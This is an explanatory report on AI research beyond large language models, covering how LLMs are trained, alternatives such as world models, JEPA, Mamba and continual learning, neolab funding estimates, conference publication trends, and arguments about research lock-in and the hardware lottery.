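# The growth of AI research outside large language models

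## What counts as research outside language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, then tuned to follow instructions, reason and act. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, which have attracted most of the funding and attention in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2022. A smaller body of research takes other approaches. Some groups train networks on video so that they learn how the physical world changes. Some let programs learn by trial and error with little or no human text. Others build robot controllers, small networks that refine an answer over many passes, or models that keep learning after release. Since 2024, investors have put tens of billions of dollars into such laboratories. These groups have little in common except that each changes some part of the standard method for making an LLM.

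### How a large language model is made

A program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) describes generation as a loop in which the model scores every candidate for the next token, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

Training uses the same prediction step on text that people have already written. Take the sentence "The cat drank the milk", treat whole words as tokens, and invent some probabilities:

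| What the model has read | Next word in the text | Probability the model gave that word |
|---|---|---|
| The | cat | 0.01 |
| The cat | drank | 0.02 |
| The cat drank | the | 0.40 |
| The cat drank the | milk | 0.50 |

On the last line the other half of the probability might go to "water" (0.30), "cream" (0.10) and, in tiny shares, to everything else in the vocabulary, which in the teaching example of *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) holds 32,000 tokens. A training step nudges the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that "milk" would get slightly more than 0.50 next time and its rivals slightly less. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity that training pushes upward as

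J(θ) = Σ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for all the weights. In words: take the logarithm of each probability in the right-hand column and add them up. For the cat the sum is about −10.1, and a model that had been certain of every word would score 0. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the right answer at every position.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Any neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and its weights set how strongly one unit acts on the next. The transformer adds a mechanism called "attention", which lets the model focus on the parts of the input that matter most (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In the example, the slot after the second "the" can draw heavily on "cat"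 and "drank" and hardly at all on the first word.

Pretraining is this exercise at a scale that occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a current open model with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 20 trillion tokens of text. NVIDIA mixed the first 15 trillion tokens for variety, drawing about 49% of them from filtered and synthetic web pages, and mixed the last 5 trillion for quality.

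The result is a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers first fine-tune it on a much smaller and cleaner set of example answers, still training it to predict the next token. They then use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. In the older variety, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, pays crowd workers to make these comparisons.

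The newer variety rewards answers that a program can check. Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 eight times and gets 408 three times. The checker gives those three attempts a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to 408. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach famous in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. Its method compares a group of the model's own attempts against fixed rules, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that it needs neither labelled data nor a second network to act as critic. Models trained this way write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The training goes beyond imitation because a route to 408 that no human wrote down earns the same reward as the textbook one.

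Most companies don't publish the details of this process, but *Olmo 3* (2025) released every stage, checkpoint and dataset, so outsiders can inspect the whole sequence.

### Four ways to depart from the recipe

A project can change the data, the objective, the architecture, or the way the model learns once training is over.

Some research outside language models changes the training data. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained transformers from scratch on various mixtures of web text, raw video, captioned images and navigation footage with the actions written in. To test whether visual data would make the models worse at language, they compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus roughly as much visual material. Adding raw video slightly improved prediction of ordinary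 web text. Adding captioned images made it somewhat worse, which the team attributes more to the odd wording of captions than to the images. On a second, less familiar body of text, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone. The default model had only 2.3 billion weights, so these results are weak evidence about models the size of commercial LLMs.

The standard example of research that changes the training objective is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an internal summary of missing or future input instead of the input's actual words or pixels.

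Architecture is a separate matter, because a group can replace the transformer and still train a model on text to predict the next token. One possible replacement is Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of fixed size. Attention instead looks back over every earlier token, which takes more computation as the text grows. NVIDIA built Nemotron 3 Ultra from a mixture of Mamba and attention layers and measured its output as 1.6 to 5.9 times faster than that of three other open models, at similar accuracy. The comparison somewhat favors NVIDIA, because the company ran its own model on its own serving software and the others on a different package.

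Another area is continual learning, which aims to change a model's weights during use without erasing earlier skills. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed between releases. An agent can save a note to a file and read it later, but Sunehag points out that the note sits outside the trained weights and that the agent has to do work to find and use it each time. An office assistant with continual learning would pick up a firm's filing rules in March and still know them in June without consulting a note.

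### Where the border blurs

LLM companies make all of these departures too. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, along with preference data for reinforcement learning. That model outputs only text, whereas Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes a transformer that takes in text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. Labels do not yet reflect these changes consistently. Stanford HAI's timeline of notable releases lists GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as "multimodal" but Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an "LLM", although it also reads images.

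Researchers are also using reinforcement learning earlier in training. *RLP* (2025) applies it during pretraining, rewarding the model for reasoning before it predicts ordinary text.

In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) proposes removing the border between LLMs and world models altogether. A world model, in the usual sense, predicts how an environment will change, often given an agent's actions. Dubois defines it as a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for getting from one state to the next. Under this definition, Dubois treats an LLM as a world model whose state is the text so far, whose only action is to add a token, and whose rule is to append that token. Dubois then describes a series of small steps away from the LLM: predicting several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then the model's own next internal state, and finally the state of a physical scene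 after an action.

This is correct as a formal claim, but it establishes little. Dubois concedes that the rule for an LLM only appends a token and that all the content is in which token it chooses, so the definition alone cannot settle whether such a model can predict what happens when someone tips a cup. The remark about data is more useful. Every step but the last can use text from the internet, which has some 10¹³ tokens. The last step needs recordings of actions and their results, and Dubois estimates that there are about 10⁹ samples. This difference makes the last step a good place to draw a border, if there is a real one on this path.

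Hybrid models make research outside LLMs hard to count. The model of Tong and colleagues, for example, trains on a weighted sum of two errors, one for the next token (weight 1) and one for images (weight 3). Someone counting strictly could defend calling it an LLM with extras, while someone counting generously could defend calling it a world-model project. Any figure for money or papers "outside LLMs" therefore depends on how the counter classifies such hybrids. It helps to ask which of the four parts a project changes and how much of the LLM is left.

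### How language models came to dominate

In its first decades, AI was mostly symbolic. Researchers wrote down facts and rules by hand, and programs reasoned over them. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, took over after 2012, when a network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. For the next several years, the most celebrated systems played games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing only against itself. Many researchers at the time expected general intelligence to come from reinforcement learning in increasingly complex simulated worlds.

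*RLP* traces text prediction to Claude Shannon in 1951 and its neural versions to 2003. The later change was in scale. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, dates the current line of models to Google's BERT in 2018, a reading model that developers had to retrain for each task and that could not write a coherent paragraph. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, often made this retraining unnecessary, because a few examples in the prompt were enough. But it scored only 43.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and trailed specially tuned systems on other tests. OpenAI then applied human feedback, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and reached 86.4% on the same exam with GPT-4 four months later.

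Reasoning models followed in late 2024, when methods from earlier game-playing research returned as a training stage for language models. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in public software projects, the best score rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026.

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, give a less technical explanation. They write that OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind a paid interface, which let it set prices and made customers dependent on it, and that the chat window led the public to mistake verbal fluency for intelligence. They label much of this as hypothesis. It may well explain why the public warmed to chatbots so fast, but it does not explain the repaired software.

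### What people mean by general intelligence

Much of the argument over alternatives to large language models is about which route leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. There is no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work, and Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar by requiring *all* economically valuable cognitive work. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the term to $100 billion in profits.

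Researchers' definitions of general intelligence tend to emphasize breadth and learning. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult across the abilities that psychologists test in people. François Chollet, a researcher known for puzzle tests of reasoning, measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills because, he argues, a developer can get high scores by using enough data. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition is the broadest of the three: the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments.

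Which approach looks closest to AGI depends largely on how AGI is defined. If AGI means getting work done, LLM agents have a strong case, and it gets stronger every few months. If it means matching the full range of human abilities, one weak ability is enough to fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the models in the 2025 test by Hendrycks and colleagues do not pass, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. Continual learning aims to close that gap.

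Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would drop the term AGI. They separate definitions based on what a system can do from those based on what it can learn to do, and they deny that humans are general at all. Even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. In place of AGI they propose a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do, and can also fill gaps where people are incapable. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that a brain is general in the way a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time or memory. Both claims can be true, and the disagreement is largely about what "general" means. Yann LeCun,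 one of the paper's four authors, proposed JEPA in 2022 and has long argued against token prediction as a road to general intelligence. He and his co-authors say the new goal points toward world models, so it suits his research much as OpenAI's definition suits a company that sells finished work.

### Growth and share

As of December 2026, LLM systems are still advancing quickly. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, on long programming and research jobs. In September, roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can break down in finite time.

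Research on alternatives to LLMs can grow without attention leaving LLMs. Suppose, with invented figures, that yearly spending on alternatives rises from 2 to 12 while spending on LLMs rises from 100 to 300. Spending on alternatives would have grown sixfold and its share of the total would have nearly doubled, from 2% to just under 4%, but LLMs would still have received 200 of the 210 in new spending.

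## How much money, talent and research has moved

Investors call many of the companies that pursue alternatives to LLMs "neolabs". A neolab is a research-first start-up, usually led by scientists who have left a large laboratory or a university, that raises large sums before it has a product. Neolabs build world models, robot controllers and, in some cases, LLMs, so their total funding overstates the money going to alternatives. It also leaves out the work on alternatives inside Google DeepMind, Meta and the universities, which is substantial but doesn't appear in funding rounds. Neolab funding is therefore only a rough guide to the money outside LLMs.

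### Two counts of neolab money

Kotite and Rosenberg, partners at the AI investment firm Radical Ventures, count more than 40 neolabs with over $40 billion in funding between them. Their count, in *The Rise of NeoLabs*, covers 2024 to June 2026. Labs that seek general intelligence account for $15 billion of that funding. The frontier labs, the few companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general models, have raised nearly $400 billion.

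On these figures, neolabs have received about 9% of the combined $440 billion. The share falls to about 3.6% if only the general-intelligence neolabs are counted alongside the frontier labs. The $400 billion includes money raised since OpenAI's founding in 2015, but the longer period makes little difference because OpenAI and Anthropic together raised only $5.3 billion before ChatGPT came out. A bigger problem is that Radical's $15 billion for general-intelligence neolabs covers both world-model developers and teams that broke away from frontier labs, some of which train LLMs. The share for general-intelligence labs that avoid LLMs must therefore be below 3.6%.

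Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, puts the total at $94.3 billion in 119 neolabs since 2024, more than twice Radical's figure. Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool", 2026) is mostly a Chinese translation of the Leonis report.

Much of the gap comes from Leonis's broader scope, which includes Mistral, a French LLM company with about $400 million in yearly revenue, as well as humanoid robots, autonomous weapons systems, generated media, drug discovery and a large group of Chinese companies. Timing probably explains some of the rest, because the translation appeared three months after Radical's report. Radical reports that neolab financing doubles every two quarters, and at that pace one more quarter would add roughly $20 billion.

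The neolab share is about 19% if Leonis's total replaces Radical's in the same fraction. Leonis also sorts its labs by how much it costs to test their ideas and how soon the results could earn money, which gives a rough breakdown of the total. The 60 labs with costly tests and slow income hold 60% of the capital, or about $57 billion. They include superintelligence labs without a product and labs working on general-purpose robots, world models, and drug and materials discovery. Another 30%, about $28 billion, went to 24 labs that could sell quickly once their research works, including makers of LLMs, coding models and defence systems. So investors have probably put tens of billions of dollars into alternatives to LLMs, if robots and scientific models count as alternatives.

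Both firms invest in the companies they count. Radical lists World Labs, Decart and Periodic Labs among its holdings and ends its report by inviting neolab founders to contact it. Leonis is less enthusiastic about the boom. It finds that only 16 of its 119 labs disclose any revenue, and it argues that investors now justify a higher price in one round partly by pointing to enthusiasm for the previous one. Still, neither firm has much reason to publish a low total, and each used its own definition of the category.

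### Checks from outside

Radical's total of $400 billion for all frontier labs looks sound when compared with figures from PitchBook, a company that sells data on private markets. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion in venture money by the end of June 2026 and Anthropic $124.3 billion. Together that is $306.2 billion, about three-quarters of Radical's total. The neolab totals can't be checked this way because investors came up with the category themselves.

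*The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026), from the venture firm NEA, compares AI research labs by valuation rather than money raised. It puts their combined private valuation at about $1.68 trillion. "Frontier generalists" account for 93.6% of that, nearly all of it in four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. The other labs, in fields from biotech to robotics to voice, make up the remaining 6.4%, or about $108 billion. Radical treats Safe Superintelligence as a neolab. Counting it among the other labs, at its reported $32 billion valuation, would raise their share to about 8.3%, close to Radical's 9% for money raised. NEA too has stakes in this market, including one in World Labs.

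Neolabs have also been raising money in a market where very large deals are common. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) reports that deals above $1 billion made up roughly half of all AI venture investment that year. By Radical's count, 13 companies in North America and Europe, excluding the frontier labs, have raised at least $1 billion in one round since the start of 2025, and eight of them are neolabs. A billion-dollar first round in 2026 is weaker evidence that the field is changing direction than it once would have been, because investors are putting that much into AI companies of nearly every kind.

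### The main rounds

The table below lists individual companies so that we can consider which of them really avoid LLMs. The entries for Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable Intelligence and Isomorphic Labs come from Radical, and those for Thinking Machines and Skild come from the Leonis report. The entries for AMI Labs, Recursive Superintelligence and River AI come from Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), an article on start-ups that reached a billion-dollar valuation within six months. The rest come from news reports: Dotson's *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (2026), Dina's *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'* (2026) and Dina's *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (2026).

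| Company | Money | Date | Does it avoid LLMs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion raised; later valuation $32 billion | 2024 | Unknown; no public roadmap |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion raised at a $12 billion valuation | 2025 | No; its first product fine-tunes LLMs |
| Ineffable Intelligence | At least $1 billion raised | Between January 2025 and June 2026 | Yes; trial and error in simulators |
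| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion raised | March 2026 | Yes; world models of the JEPA type |
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million raised | May 2026 | Unknown; no public model |
| Odyssey | $310 million raised | June 2026 | Yes; world models |
| Psibot | Valuation $1.48 billion | July 2026 | Probably; world models for robots |
| River AI | $1.1 billion raised | August 2026 | No; adapts open LLMs for companies |
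| Emulate | Up to $700 million, still in talks | September 2026 | Probably; world models |
| Skild | Valuation $14 billion | By September 2026 | Unclear; many robot models start from one trained on text and images |
| Isomorphic Labs | At least $1 billion raised | Between January 2025 and June 2026 | Yes, but it designs drugs |

AMI Labs is the clearest bet against LLMs. Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that its founder, Yann LeCun, left Meta to build world models. According to Huxiu, LeCun first sought €500 million and raised €890 million, the largest seed round in European history. The company plans to spend its first year only on research and hopes to build fairly general systems within three to five years.

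River AI is called a neolab, but its funding counts as LLM investment because its service takes an open LLM and tunes it to a customer's needs in 15 to 20 minutes. It raised slightly more than AMI Labs. Safe Superintelligence is harder to classify. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with a safe superintelligence as its only planned product. Investors valued it at $32 billion within about a year without any public account of its method, so counting it as an alternative to LLMs would be a guess.

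Some companies invest in other kinds of AI without betting against LLMs. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, trains models for drug design, and its success or failure would reveal little about whether LLMs can lead to general intelligence. The software company SAP bought Prior Labs in May 2026, committing more than €1 billion. Joshi and colleagues explain that SAP did so because general LLMs do not handle tables of data well enough. A buyer can believe that and still expect LLMs to do nearly everything else.

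Specialised companies make up a large part of the boom. Radical names seven companies outside the United States that have raised a billion dollars or more in one round since the start of 2025. Mistral and Cohere build LLMs, Wayve and Waabi work on self-driving vehicles, and Isomorphic Labs works on drugs. Only Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs are trying to reach general intelligence with an approach other than LLMs.

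Huxiu's nine companies divide in a similar way. Three adapt AI to individual people or firms, and three make robots or robot parts. The remaining three are developing what they expect the next generation of AI to be built on: AMI Labs, Recursive Superintelligence, and a company working on both digital and physical agents. The founder of that last company, Lin Junyang, led Alibaba's Qwen language models. Only one of the nine companies, which sells robot hands, makes a profit.

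### Where the founders come from

More than 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind, according to Radical Ventures, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. Emulate's founders, for example, worked on Genie, DeepMind's family of world models. Radical attributes DeepMind's lead to its years of work on games and proteins, which attracted the researchers who are now leaving. Many of them became known before LLMs dominated the field.

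Leonis studied 284 founders and found that their backgrounds differ by region, according to the translation in Sina Tech. In the United States, many founders trained at large industrial labs such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. In Europe, most come from DeepMind. Chinese founders more often come from universities. Jifeng Dai, a Tsinghua University professor, raised $300 million in June 2026 for a company that tunes open models and builds agents.

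Academics in the United States start such companies too. Radical says teams from Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Harvard, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon have raised money without having worked in industry. In November 2026 the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin launched Noeri with $110 million for self-improving AI, according to Dina's *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (2026).

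Leonis estimates that only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead a training run near the frontier, so a few dozen departures from one laboratory are a significant loss. By the same measure, 284 founders is a large number, even though many of those in robotics or drug discovery were never among those few thousand. But the new companies are small. Recursive Superintelligence has fewer than 30 people, including former researchers from Meta, DeepMind and OpenAI, and River AI has about 20.

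Leaving a frontier lab is also weak evidence that someone has given up on LLMs. Igor Babuschkin worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and co-founded xAI before starting River AI, which sells a service built on LLMs. Lin spent six years at Alibaba and brought the reputation of its language models to the new company. LeCun, however, left Meta over the direction of its research, and most of AMI's core team followed him. Founder counts include all three without distinguishing why they left.

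People also move from start-ups back to large companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the founders of three earlier AI start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character respectively, along with much of their staff. Leonis treats such deals as setting a minimum price for a neolab, since a strong team keeps its value even if the company fails. Radical expects similar deals for some of today's neolabs and warns that established labs can offer ten times the pay. Nobody appears to have published a count of these returns, so the net movement of talent is unknown.

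### What researchers publish

Most AI research has never been about language models. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. About 118,000 of the 2024 publications covered computer vision, 53,000 natural language processing and 5,000 robotics, with many papers in more than one category. These totals include work by groups that have never used LLMs, such as some in medical imaging, so a move away from LLMs is easier to see in how the mix of topics has changed at the conferences where leading AI researchers publish.

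*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers from five of those conferences between 2017 and 2025. It counts keywords extracted from each paper, treating variants such as "LLM" and "large language model" as one keyword. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword up to 2022. The table gives some of the later counts, with shares calculated from the study's yearly totals. Diffusion models, which mostly generate images and video, start from random noise and remove it step by step. State space models are the family of running-summary architectures that includes Mamba.

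| Keyword | Papers in 2023 | Papers in 2025 | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 944 | 3,720 | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Diffusion model | 757 | 2,101 | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| State space model | 3 | 42 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| World model | 4 | 40 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| All papers | 12,121 | 19,800 | | |

The number of papers that use the term "world model" grew tenfold in two years but was still only one paper in 500. The true figure is higher, since a paper on predicting video or planning in a simulator may never use the term, but no plausible correction would bring it close to the number of papers on language models.

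Khanbayov and Kurban also built a signal for spotting topics about to take off, based on how new a topic is, how fast it is growing, how many conferences it has reached and how large it already is. World models met all four conditions in 2025. When they tested the signal on 2022 data, it flagged 71 topics, and 19 of them later at least tripled. World models therefore have better odds of tripling than the average topic, whose rate was 13.5%, but about three in four flagged topics did not triple.

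Keyword counts miss LLM papers that use other words, so for *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a small LLM read the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences and decide which ones concerned LLMs. The number of LLM papers rose from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024. In 2024 they made up 67% of papers at ACL, the main conference on language processing, and 21% at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, up from 2% in 2019. LLM research was also spreading into fields that might have been expected to supply the alternatives, with 8% of papers at the vision conference CVPR and 4% at the robotics conference ICRA.

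By at least one measure, some topics grew faster than LLMs. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares papers from 2022–2024 with those from 2019–2021. It finds that LLM papers increased by a factor of 2.39, but seven of the ten fastest-growing topics, including diffusion models, were in vision. Offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded experience instead of acting for itself, was among the five topics that shrank most.

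### Fewer "LLM" papers, more "agent" papers

One set of figures seems to show researchers leaving LLMs. *The Pulse of AI Research*, a personal data project, sorted about 106,000 preprints into 20 topics by the words in their abstracts. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the LLM topic fell from 8.9% of papers to 7.2%, while the agent topic rose from 4.2% to 7.9% and use of the phrase "world model" roughly doubled.

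The sorting method can produce this pattern with no change in what anyone studies. For example, a group might publish a paper in early 2025 on getting an LLM to book flights. The abstract uses the term "large language model" repeatedly, so the paper is sorted under LLMs. A year later the group writes a follow-up and calls the program an "agent", because by then readers assume that an LLM runs it. That paper is sorted under agents, so the LLM topic loses a paper even though the group still works on LLMs.

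Much of the apparent shift away from LLMs disappears when related topics are counted together. Reasoning, which in these papers mostly means reasoning by LLMs, rose from 2.2% of papers to 4.3%. LLMs, agents and reasoning together rose from 15.3% to 19.4%, though this total is only a rough measure of LLM research because some agent papers involve no language model.

Papers that are certainly about LLMs provide a better test, and agents are rising there too. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) examines papers that propose new tests of LLMs. Agents and tool-using systems were the subject of 152 of 1,683 such papers (9.0%) in the first eight months of 2024 and 1,624 of 5,734 (28.3%) in 2026. The rise in agents is therefore largely a change in what LLM researchers work on. Tests of language and communication nearly doubled, from 334 to 647, but their share of the total fell.

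### What grew, and what gained share

Neolab funding has grown very fast in absolute terms. Until early 2024, all model companies outside the frontier labs together raised less than $1 billion a quarter. According to Radical Ventures, neolabs raised about seven times the $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised before ChatGPT in the year before its report, and nearly five times that sum in the last two quarters. These multiples work out to about $37 billion for the year and about $26 billion for its second half, which was around 2.4 times the first-half total.

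Funding for general-purpose AI appears to have grown faster than funding for neolabs. PitchBook's "horizontal platforms" category took in $197 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $110 billion in all of 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*. That quarter's total was more than three and a half times the average for a half-year in 2025. Neolabs therefore probably received a smaller share of new money over those months, even though their own funding more than doubled. The comparison is inexact because the periods do not match exactly and PitchBook's category may include some neolabs.

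A few LLM companies account for most of this funding. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records thanks to OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a single OpenAI round of $122 billion, three times the total in Radical's neolab count and more than the total in Leonis's. AI companies raised $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion that went to US start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026). The roughly $26 billion that neolabs raised in two quarters would be about 7% of that AI total, and some of it went to neolabs that build LLMs.

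Over a longer period, neolabs did gain share early on, going from almost nothing before 2024 to somewhere between 9% and 19% of the money raised by neolabs and frontier labs together.

The number of conference papers on alternatives to LLMs has also grown faster than their share. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied published 7,679 more papers in 2025 than in 2023. Papers with a language-model keyword accounted for 2,776 of the increase, or 36%, and papers on world models for 36, or about 0.5%. Reinforcement learning, the oldest of the alternatives, grew from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but its share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Part of its recent growth comes from researchers who use reinforcement learning to train LLMs.

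## Why investors and researchers turned to alternatives

Most AI researchers work within the same paradigm, a shared approach to data, training objectives, architecture and hardware. Leaving it is expensive, even for people who think it has serious faults. This is called lock-in: a paradigm stays dominant partly because tools, skills, hardware and money are already devoted to it. In nuclear power, a common example, early military demand led the industry to settle on the light-water reactor, which was less suitable for civilian use. Anyone who funds or builds an alternative to LLMs has to overcome the same kind of pressure.

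### Why a field stays on one path

A popular technology attracts trained staff and compatible software, which make it more useful and so more popular. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) cites a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and maintaining a second-best one. If the dominant technology later disappoints, everybody benefits from having an alternative, but the people who maintained it receive only a small part of that benefit. Most researchers therefore work on the dominant technology, even though the field would be better off with more variety.

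*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) applies this reasoning to machine learning. Suppose one student wants to classify images with a neural network and another with a Bayesian method, which reasons explicitly about probabilities. The first student downloads a free software library, copies settings from published papers and has a decent result within a week. The second has to write much of the code and has few colleagues to ask. If the neural network performs better, the next student has even more reason to choose one. Each decision to exploit the known method makes the next one easier, so a fair comparison of the two methods would require similar investment in both.

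Fishman and Hancox-Li offer some evidence that a design can seem better because more engineering work has gone into it. Transformers overtook convolutional networks, an older design, on image tasks. When researchers gave convolutional networks some of the engineering improvements that had come with transformers, the two were competitive again on large image datasets. Ideas can also be neglected when they are easy to try. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe a way to make artificial neurons more like biological ones that would often take a change to a single line of code. It has not caught on, which they attribute to researchers' lack of interest in imitating biology.

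Klinger and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research had actually narrowed. They collected 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020, picked out the AI papers by subject label and vocabulary, and had an algorithm sort the abstracts into topics. After they discarded vague ones, 557 topics remained. They then used three measures of diversity:

- Balance depends on how evenly the papers spread across topics.
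- The Weitzman measure depends on how different the topics are from one another, whatever the number of papers in each.
- The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them.

For example, if two topics at a distance of 0.8 each have half the papers, the Rao-Stirling product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If one topic has 90% of the papers, the product falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072. The Weitzman measure is the same in both cases because both topics still have papers.

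Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, then stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman measure levelled off at a different time. So the field stopped broadening while it was growing extremely fast. This is a weaker finding than the narrowing in the paper's title, though diversity did fall in some of the paper's checks with other methods.

Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that company research was less diverse than other research on all three measures. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. They ran 18 versions of a regression on 188 organisations, and only five showed a statistically significant difference between companies and the rest. In all five, companies were narrower. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. Companies also published disproportionately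 on reinforcement learning, which is now considered an alternative to LLMs.

The data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the study describes the rise of deep learning in general. In later keyword counts by Khanbayov and Kurban, the share of papers on language models more than doubled in two years, which suggests that concentration has continued.

Researchers who agree on an answer early can overlook a better one for decades. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, give the example of peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers settled on excess stomach acid. A few kept studying bacteria, and in 1984 they produced decisive evidence that bacteria were responsible. Singer and Garzino Demo see a similar risk in AI benchmarks, because a top score brings a lab press coverage, investment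 and recruits, and a team that tries something else gives those up. They propose using diverse teams of AI agents, but those agents could all be LLMs, so the proposal would not necessarily end the dominance of LLMs.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase to describe one source of lock-in, in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

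Neural networks suit graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed for video games. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic circuits that can do them at the same time. The layer's whole calculation is a matrix multiplication, an operation that chip designers have spent years making faster.

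Spiking neural networks run inefficiently on GPUs. Each unit responds only when its inputs change, as in the brain, where this saves energy. On a GPU, this irregular activity leaves much of the chip idle. If an ordinary network kept 90% of a chip busy and a spiking network only 1%, the spiking network would have to do the same job with a ninetieth of the calculations to finish in the same time. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that researchers have proposed spiking networks since the 1990s, but that these never caught on, largely because of standard hardware.

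Conventional neural networks once lost this lottery. Researchers introduced many of the key ideas between the 1950s and the 1980s, but the methods worked at scale only in the 2010s, when chips were fast enough and there was enough data. On the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind compare two projects from 2012. Google's DistBelief used tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, while AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest that year, was trained on two GPUs.

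One explanation for deep learning's success is that it happened to suit the available hardware. The opposing view is that suiting the hardware is a real merit and deep learning won fairly. This view draws on the "bitter lesson" of the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton, that methods making the best use of growing computing power win in the end. Both accounts fit the history, because nobody knows how the losing methods would have done after decades of investment in chips designed for them.

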